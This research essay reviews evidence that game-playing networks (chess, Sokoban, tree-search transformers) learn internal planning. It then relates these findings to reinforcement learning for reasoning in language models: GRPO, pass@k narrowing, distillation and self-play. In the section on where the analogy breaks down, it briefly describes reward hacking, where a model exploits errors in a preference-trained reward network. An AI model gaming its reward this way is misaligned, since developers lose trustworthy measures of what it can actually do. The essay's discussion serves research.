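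T82 doesn't isolate the effect of the visit counts, though. Its value output shares all 15 layers with the policy output, so game results shaped the same computations. Its training positions also came from self-play by another network. T82 shows only that a network can learn look-ahead without playing its own training games.

### Networks that imitate engines and people

The ChessBench transformers learned to predict Stockfish's scores, which also come from a search, so look-ahead should help them too. Jenner and colleagues suggest that these transformers may have learned to look ahead, because they resemble T82 in architecture and strength. No known study has looked directly for future moves inside a ChessBench network, or inside one of the Maia networks, which imitate human players.

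The nearest substitute is *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a pretrained image-editing model on pictures of chess puzzles. The model learned to mark the best first move by tinting one square blue and another red. The labels were engine-checked puzzle solutions, and the model received no written rules and ran no search.

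They then trained linear probes to identify the squares of the opponent's reply and the player's next move. The table gives average precision, which is 100 percent when the probe always ranks the right squares first.

| Input to the probe | Opponent's reply | Player's next move |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the board | 32.1% | 38.0% |
| Board and the correct first move | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Image model before chess training | 39.2% | 39.0% |
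| Image model after chess training | 47.8% | 47.1% |

Chess training improved the probe's predictions of both later moves by about six or seven points over the best baseline. As with the probe on T82, this modest gain might come from facts about the present position that help predict the later moves. Razlighi and colleagues did not test whether changing the features the probe uses would change the first move.

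The model seems to do more than follow simple rules. On 462 puzzles where Stockfish had to search at least six half-moves deep to settle on the answer, a version trained on three million puzzles found the correct first move 38.3 percent of the time. A rule that plays checkmate if possible, otherwise the best capture, and otherwise a check, found it 20.6 percent of the time. But a network that had learned many patterns could also beat that rule without planning.

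### Planning learned from reward alone

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks with no teacher and no search. The training was model-free, meaning the system had no explicit model of the game in which to try out moves. Their main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network earned reward for getting boxes onto targets and for finishing the level, and lost a little for every step.

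Their network, called DRC, keeps a separate memory for each square and updates it mainly from neighbouring squares. In the main version, three layers run three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue earlier work, whereas T82 starts afresh in every position.

After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99 percent of test levels, compared with 84 percent for a rival architecture with built-in simulation of future steps. When DRC was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance dropped by only 3.5 percent. It also solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start. We would expect a planner to do all this, but Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour, so their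 results don't show what the network computes.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on a DRC network's internal activations to predict, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move. During training, readable plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra time.

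To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's directions to the network's memory, marking the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. For routes that a box had to take, this made the network solve the level the long way in 56 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random directions of similar size. For routes that the character had to walk, the success rates were 90 to 99 percent with the probe's directions and 28 to 34 percent with random ones.

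Jenner and colleagues do not report testing T82 by inserting a different future move, so on this point the evidence for planning is stronger in Sokoban than in chess.

The levels in that test were handmade and simple. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on standard hard levels. The probe predicted over 90 percent of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the network's action to match 49 percent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when a case counted as a success if the change worked for any of the three other directions that did not obviously trap the box.

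### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the method to particular weights. DRC has 96 channels, each of which stores one number for every square. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the character will leave that square in a certain direction. The network builds its paths like this:

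1. Some weights detect boxes and targets and start short pieces of path beside them.
2. Other weights lengthen the pieces one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path that has run into trouble and erase its last few steps, so that another path can grow.
4. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

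The researchers identified 59 channels that hold paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 percent. Although the network had trained only on 10 × 10 grids, it solved a 40 × 40 level when the researchers strengthened the path-lengthening weights by a factor of 1.4, as they had predicted from this account.

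Researchers disagree about whether this is search. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem at once. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense of generating several plans, predicting how well each would turn out and picking the best. They could not find a value for each plan inside the network. In the later account, paths compete and the one with the stronger activation wins, but this would be a comparison of plans only if activation strength reflected how good each plan is.

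Planning may also be unusually easy to learn and detect in Sokoban. The game has no opponent whose replies could disrupt a plan, and the network's memory has the same layout as the grid.

### Supervised learning can produce a stepwise method

The clearest supervised case comes from an artificial task. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues studied a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million weights that finds paths through trees. Its input is a list of the tree's connections and a goal.

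Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and C leads to F and G. If the goal is F, the correct first step from A is C, but nothing about A or its two branches shows this. The network starts at the goal and works upwards, from F to C and then to A, which needs no guessing because each point has only one parent. It climbs about one level per layer. If the goal is too far away for its six layers, it also climbs from several other points at the same time and joins the resulting paths.

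Brinkmann and colleagues support this account with causal tests. Without reward or self-play, their network learned a general method for choosing a first step by working through later ones. Chess is a much messier problem than theirs, because a network rarely knows the final position in advance and an opponent makes every second move.

A transformer may need fewer layers if it can write out its intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer that, on a related task, writes out the path from the goal back to the root and then reverses it.

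### What could explain the pattern?

| Network | Learned from | Played its own training games | Evidence of future steps inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| T82 | Another model's searches and game results | No | Probes and causal tests |
| ChessBench transformers | Engine scores | No | No test found |
| Maia | Human moves | No | No test found |
| Image model | Engine-checked best moves | No | Probes only |
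| Sokoban network | Reward | Yes | Probes and causal tests |
| Tree transformer | Solved examples | No | Causal tests |

One explanation is that the content of the training target matters most. A target that depends on later moves rewards a network for working them out, and a more detailed target should make this easier to learn. Razlighi and colleagues tested the effect of detail using video models and simple maps. Each map had two corridors of equal length, and a single wall somewhere in one of them determined the correct first move. They trained all the models on the same 40,000 maps for the same number of steps.

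A model that learned to draw only the first move chose correctly 99.4 percent of the time when the wall was one cell away, but 57.8 percent of the time at three cells. From five cells onwards, it did no better than chance. A model that also learned to draw the next eight moves was at least 99 percent accurate up to eight cells and 91.6 percent accurate at twelve. Learning to draw a continuation of almost the same length that left the route did not help from five cells onwards, so the gain depended on drawing the right moves.

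However, the model trained on first moves alone caught up after eight times as much training, solving every test map. In this task, the more detailed target sped up learning to use distant information but was not necessary for it.

The chess results are harder to interpret. Training a video model on the whole solution of each puzzle raised its first-move accuracy from 33.7 to 41.7 percent. The gain was largest on puzzles with only one move to find, at 14.7 points, and was about six points on the longest puzzles. If training on whole solutions had mainly taught the model to look further ahead, the longest puzzles should have gained most. The continuation the model drew was also a poor check on its first move, because of what Razlighi and colleagues call "wishful thinking". After a wrong first move, the model drew the opponent's best reply only 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.4 percent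 after a correct one.

T82 and the tree transformer show that a network can learn to plan without acting and experiencing the results, but acting can teach things that a fixed set of examples may leave out. The Sokoban network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that its plan improved about 60 percent faster per step during these circles than at comparable times. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it stood still instead of taking many of the circling steps.

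Training by reward apparently taught the network to delay until its plan was ready. A network trained to imitate a perfect solver might still learn to build plans, but its training data would contain no such delays, because a perfect solver takes no unnecessary steps.

Depth and the difficulty of the task could also matter more than the training signal. Hubinger and colleagues argue that learned optimization is more likely when a task is so varied that one general procedure takes less of a network's capacity than a separate rule for each case. Sokoban, chess and the tree task all fit that description. Guez and colleagues trained networks on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 Sokoban levels, and comparing those networks could test the idea. If variety encourages planning, the networks trained on the largest set should have the clearest internal plans, but Guez and colleagues compared only how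 many levels the networks solved.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect a built-in tree search to reduce the benefit of learning one inside the network. On that view, Lc0's networks should benefit less from learning to look ahead than networks that always play without search. But T82's training works against this effect, because the network had to predict the search's result without using the search.

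The evidence on depth is mixed. The tree transformer needs one layer for each level it climbs. In Sokoban, a DRC network with nine different layers solved 94 percent of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5 percent for three layers run three times. A single layer run nine times did worse. All three used about the same amount of sequential computation, so the number of different layers must matter too. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan with causal effects in a ResNet, an ordinary layered network that starts afresh at each step, so memory between moves isn't essential.

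It is hard to choose between these explanations mainly because every network that researchers have tested on tasks where planning helps has shown at least some sign of planning. Finding a network that played equally well without look-ahead would be more informative than another positive result.

### The missing experiment

A proper comparison would train one architecture on one set of positions and change only the training target. ChessBench would be a good starting point because its positions come from real games with recorded moves and results, and Stockfish has scored every legal move. It lacks only the visit counts from search. Running 800 simulations for each of its about 530 million positions would take roughly 424 billion simulations, less than half the number in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, though a tenth of the positions might be enough.

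To separate the target from the effect of acting, each target would need two versions where possible.

| Target | Fixed positions | Positions from the network's own games |
|---|---|---|
| Human moves | On record | Not possible, because the players can't label new positions |
| Engine values | Already in ChessBench | Stockfish labels each new position |
| Visit counts | A search labels each position | The same search labels each new position |
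| Game results | On record | The network learns from its own wins and losses |

All the visit counts should come from the same kind of search, guided by the same frozen network. Otherwise the teacher would improve in one version but not the other. Every network should also choose its move in a single pass, because comparing the values of the positions one move ahead would give some networks extra computation.

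Playing strength would be the hardest factor to match between the networks. A network trained on human moves would probably be weaker than one trained on engine values, and it might look ahead less for that reason alone. The researchers could compare the networks at equal ratings by using earlier versions of the stronger ones. But those versions would have had less training, so the researchers would also need to compare the networks after equal training.

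All the networks should then take the same tests. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that T82 solved, but applying that rule to each network would give each a different set. It would be fairer to use the puzzles that all the networks solve, and to analyze separately those that only some solve. The tests should cover the third move and, as in Cruz's work, the fifth and seventh. Each network would need several training runs, because a difference between single runs could be due to either the target or chance.

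If networks of equal strength all looked equally far ahead, their depth and the difficulty of the task would be a better explanation than the training method. If networks trained on engine values and visit counts consistently looked further ahead than those trained on human moves, the content of the training target would be the more likely explanation. If networks that learned from their own games looked further ahead than those trained on the same target with fixed positions, then choosing moves during training would matter, or at least the positions those moves lead to.

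Sokoban would be a much easier place to start, because the network has only 1.29 million weights and the probes and interventions already exist. Guez and colleagues trained the same DRC networks both by reward and by imitating an expert, but they report only how accurately the imitators predicted the expert's moves. Applying the probes and interventions to an imitator would show whether it builds the same paths as a reward-trained network. Giving the imitator a few extra steps before its first move would show whether it benefits from them.

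## What does the record in games predict for training language models to reason?

A large language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, raises the probability the model gives to the tokens that people wrote. This is behavioural cloning with tokens in place of moves. Developers can then train the model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer. If the answer is right, the update makes the whole attempt more likely, much as AlphaGo's self-play reinforced every move of a won game.

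If the analogy holds, the results in games suggest four predictions:

- Training on checked answers should improve a model's typical answer but narrow its range, as self-play without a penalty narrowed the chess policy.
- A small model should learn well from a strong reasoner's outputs by plain supervised training, as the ChessBench networks learned from Stockfish.
- Human demonstrations should be dispensable where a program can check the results, as human games were for AlphaGo Zero.
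- Without tree search, reinforcement learning should need useful answers that already have a reasonable probability, as AlphaStar needed human replays.

### How a model learns from checked answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. For each question, the model made 16 attempts, and a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compared them with one another. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is:

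A_i = (r_i − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26, so the update strongly reinforces the rare success. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 attempts 85 percent of the time.

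R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. AlphaGo Zero played about as many games in its three-day run, but it got a training target from search for every move, whereas R1-Zero got one score for a piece of reasoning that could run to thousands of tokens.

### Does the range of answers narrow?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

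Suppose a model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Original model, A | Original model, B | Original average | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 94% | 15% | 55% | 50% |
| 32 | 100% | 48% | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 50% |

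The trained model is almost three times as accurate on one attempt, but the original is ahead from seven attempts onwards.

In practice p is unknown, so Yue and colleagues drew n attempts, counted the c correct ones and estimated pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one success in four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50 percent. Putting the observed success rate of 25 percent into the simpler formula would give 44 percent, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

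They compared open models, most of them with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-weight model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The next table shows results for a 7-billion-weight model on competition problems it had not trained on.

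| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised single-attempt accuracy by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, three of which left pass@256 on these problems slightly above the original model's. A short training run may therefore avoid most of the narrowing.

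A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, especially over many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level word problems, the original model had solved 25 problems with success rates below 5 percent, and it had written at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The original models also overtook the trained models in programming, where luck is an even less likely explanation because an answer has to pass every test.

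The trained models also solved few problems that the original models had not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the original had failed, and failed to solve four that the original had solved.

Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the original's, a remedy that might have helped AlphaGo's self-play policy. The trained model then solved slightly more problems over many attempts, but still fewer than the original. A KL penalty, which had preserved much of the chess policy's variety, didn't help either. With a weight of 0.001, it left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This result comes from one weight in one set-up,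 so it is weak evidence about penalties in general.

### Can training also add new solutions?

Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods don't give a model reasoning abilities that the original lacked. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that the total can fall even when the model finds new solutions. If p is the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, then pass@k, its chance of solving the problem at least once in k attempts, rises with p at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). At 256 attempts, this rate is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1 percent, and practically zero when p is 12.5 percent. More training on problems the model already solves one time in eight barely raises pass@256 but continues to narrow the policy.

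Researchers trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model for 20 passes over its problem set. Between the fifth pass and the last, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Training made some problems solvable that the original model had failed 256 times, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number within 256 attempts.

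Chen and colleagues then trained the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, which standard GRPO skips. This training raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult tests. Since every attempt was wrong, the update could only make those answers less likely, which left more probability for answers the model had not tried. Their full method gives most weight to these problems and ignores those the model often solves. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, but that is only three more problems out of 30. On three larger tests, the gain over the original was between zero and 0.4 points.

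A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. If it has a 0.1 percent chance of solving the problem on each attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time. The original model may therefore have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems.

In long answers, choosing better among known solutions is hard to distinguish from gaining a new ability. If a solution takes 20 independent decisions and the model gets each right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy per decision to 90 percent, it will succeed 12 percent of the time without having learned any new kind of step. Errors compound over a long solution as they do over a long game, so modest gains per step can make a practically unsolvable problem solvable.

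This may be what happened in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), where a model that reads images and text learned to find routes through mazes. On mazes that took at least five steps or two turns, the original model found essentially no valid routes in up to 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10 percent of the two-turn mazes. That is stronger evidence of expansion than three extra competition problems. But a long maze combines the same moves as a short one, while a hard mathematics problem may need an idea that easier problems don't teach.

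*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says the case for expansion depends on novel tasks and long enough training. It concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens selection where the original model already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives a two-stage account that also allows for both effects, but leaves open which starting models favor expansion and where the ceiling is.

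*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that rewarding right answers lumps together three jobs: preserving rare solutions, sharpening reliable ones and discovering new ones. Its method protects problems that the original model solves only occasionally, and most of the method's advantage comes from not losing them. For discovery, the paper recommends other tools, such as distillation, search or a curriculum of graded problems. This fits the chess result of Miłosz and colleagues, who found that self-play corrected no mistake if the right move had started with a probability below 5 percent.

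### Copying a stronger reasoner

DeepSeek followed R1-Zero with R1, a stronger model trained in several stages. DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 training examples, then trained smaller open models to predict them, with no reinforcement learning. To test whether a small model could do as well without R1's examples, it also trained a 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The figures, from *DeepSeek-R1*, are for single attempts.

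| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME. Its examples came from a model with 671 billion weights that had itself learned partly by reinforcement. The small model gained more from this teacher than from its own trial and error, but there would have been less to copy without the teacher's reinforcement learning. Because the result depends on the quality of the examples, it doesn't show that supervised prediction is the better method. For the same reason, AlphaGo Zero's victory over a network trained on amateur games didn't show that self-play is better.

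Distillation also seems to widen the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts they tested.

A student model trained on R1's outputs has an advantage over the ChessBench networks, which were trained only on Stockfish's scores and not on the search that produced them. The student learns to write out the intermediate steps, and it can carry out the same kind of steps on a new problem.

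A model can also learn from its own answers. One stage of R1's training used rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers and the developers keep the good ones as training examples. This resembles Expert Iteration with a weaker expert, because AlphaZero's search can try any legal move and follow it to later positions, while filtering finds only answers that the model already writes sometimes. If lessons from one problem didn't carry over to others, perfect filtering with k attempts could raise single-attempt accuracy no higher than the old pass@k. For the model in the table of training steps, that would still be a rise from 10 to 69 percent, while none of the algorithms that Yue and colleagues tested raised its accuracy above 29 percent.

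### R1-Zero is closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during reinforcement learning, without any demonstrations of how to reason. It started from a model that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this text contained many examples of reasoning, and that some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. The pretrained model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. AlphaGo's policy likewise learned from human moves before it began self-play, whereas AlphaGo Zero, which R1-Zero's name recalls, started from random weights.

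DeepSeek tested whether a model needs text from other reasoning models to learn to reason. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning models. The trained model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for a version trained in the usual way to follow instructions. It therefore didn't need text from another reasoning model, but it had still learned from human mathematics.

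In early experiments, two other small models, one also with 7 billion weights, did not improve meaningfully on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning needs a large enough model. But the mathematics model of the same size did improve, so a model's earlier training data may matter as well as its size.

R1-Zero's results partly confirm the prediction about human demonstrations. When DeepSeek added a few thousand conversational examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning, an instruction-following score rose from 46.6 to 71.7 percent, but accuracy on AIME fell from 77.9 to 59.0 percent. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. After further training stages, R1 reached 79.8 percent on AIME, only 1.9 points above R1-Zero, but was far better at open-ended requests.

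Human data helped mostly with conventions, as in Diplomacy. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, which doesn't lower the reward when a program checks only the answer. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

### Self-play for language models

R1-Zero trained on a fixed set of questions and had no opponent. *Absolute Zero* (2025) proposes a closer equivalent of self-play, in which one model both sets and solves programming tasks:

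1. The model sees some earlier tasks and proposes a new one, such as a short program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program, rejects it if it is unsafe or gives inconsistent results, and records the output.
3. The model has to work out one part of the task from the others, for example the output from the program and the input.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model according to how it did.

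The algorithm checks answers by running code instead of using a human answer key, and the tasks can become harder as the model improves. But the "zero" in its name refers only to the training tasks. The algorithm still requires a pretrained language model, which also writes the first tasks, so it too resembles AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero.

*SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models to reason through self-play in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Because the model plays copies of itself, the difficulty rises with its skill. However, KataGo and AlphaStar suggest that such a model could still have weaknesses that its copies never exploit. Better play would also have to carry over to problems outside the games, which was never a goal for chess or Go networks.

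### Teaching a language model chess by reinforcement

Chess offers a test of how much a model has to know beforehand. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three language models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each prompt described the board and listed the legal moves, and the model reasoned in text before choosing one.

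One study compared two rewards for training language models on chess puzzles. The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for anything else. The dense reward was the winning chance that the 270M ChessBench transformer gave the chosen move. With the sparse reward, two of the three models failed completely. A model that picks at random from 29 legal moves would miss the solution in all eight attempts about 75 percent of the time, and would then learn nothing from them. The dense reward can still be higher for a reasonable wrong move than for a blunder.

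The models trained with the dense reward did better than versions trained by supervised learning to output the best move directly. But they levelled off at solving 25 to 30 percent of puzzles, while the network supplying the reward solves 95 percent. Training first on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model made their explanations fuller but did not raise this limit, and one model got worse.

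Hwang and colleagues think the models had too little knowledge of chess. Before the chess training, they asked the models to write down the position after one to five given moves, and no model ever got it right. When the models had to choose the better of two moves, the best model scored 53.7 percent, barely above chance.

This diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Writing out a whole position is a strict test, since one misplaced piece makes the answer wrong. The training set was also tiny compared with ChessBench's 530 million positions, so the models may have needed more practice as well as more knowledge. A better test would teach a model chess from game records and then repeat the same reinforcement learning. Karvonen's small network learned to play reasonable chess from game records alone, so chess knowledge can come from predicting text. *ChessArena*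 (2025) follows roughly this order, training on chess discussions and then on games before applying GRPO.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always need a good prior. AlphaZero started without one, but search supplied its training targets. OpenAI Five had a designed reward, much like Hwang and colleagues' dense reward. Without human replays, AlphaStar had neither search nor a designed reward, and it played very badly. The record in games therefore supports the narrower prediction that a good prior matters most when there is no search and the reward comes only at the end.

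### Where the analogy breaks down

A chess program can compute exactly which position follows each move. A language model can also compute exactly what text results from adding a token, but no rule establishes whether a half-finished argument is sound. If the model's actions affect people or equipment, it also can't predict the results with certainty.

The final check is also less complete than in games. Rules can check a mathematical answer and tests can check a program, but for open-ended requests DeepSeek had to use a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A model can learn to exploit that network's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer use could lead to hacking. Even a reliable answer key can reward bad reasoning. When Yue and colleagues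 checked six of the hardest AIME problems that a trained model had answered correctly, they found sound reasoning for only four.

In self-play, the opponent improves with the learner, so the games stay close, whereas a fixed set of problems gets easier as the model improves. Over the 20 passes that Chen and colleagues studied, the share of training weight on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16 to 64 percent.

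These differences make reinforcement learning harder for language models than for game programs, but language models have the advantage of being able to write out their reasoning. A searchless chess network uses the same number of layers for every position, whereas R1 can write more when a problem is harder. On competition problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It can try an approach, notice a mistake and go back, which gives it some of the benefits AlphaZero gets from tree search. The limits of chess networks that answer in a single pass are therefore weak evidence of what such a model can work out.

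### Experience or prior knowledge?

Researchers disagree about how capable language models can become through trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that models trained this way will surpass people at any task that a program can reliably check. It adds that exceeding human intelligence may still require stronger pretrained models and more reinforcement learning. AlphaZero is the best precedent for the prediction, because the result of every game it played could be checked exactly and it became far stronger than any human player.

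Hwang and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that reinforcement learning amplifies what pretraining supplied but can't create missing knowledge of a field. Yue and colleagues suggest a reason. There are so many possible texts that a model without pretraining would almost never earn a reward. Even with pretraining, most answers that stray far from familiar ones are nonsense, and training on those failures pushes the model back towards what it already knew.

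Yue and colleagues don't regard this as a permanent limit on reinforcement learning. The methods they tested give a model one attempt at a fixed problem and a single score for it. They suggest letting the model act repeatedly in an environment, observe the results and revise its approach. They connect this with what Richard Sutton and David Silver, the lead author of the AlphaGo papers, called the "era of experience" in 2025. Such training could reward partial progress and expose the model to situations that no human text describes. The record in games partly supports this hope, but AlphaZero and OpenAI Five learned in simulators that could run millions of games quickly, and many real tasks have no such simulator.

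The evidence for a ceiling comes mostly from models with no more than 32 billion weights, and Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger ones. R1, which has 671 billion weights, solved 79.8 percent of AIME 2024 problems on one attempt and 90.0 percent within 64 attempts. Researchers could test the ceiling at about 20 times the size by giving R1's pretrained model the same 64 attempts. If the pretrained model also reached 90 percent, reinforcement learning would mainly have made R1 more reliable on problems the pretrained model could already solve. If it fell well short, the ceiling found in smaller models would not apply to R1.
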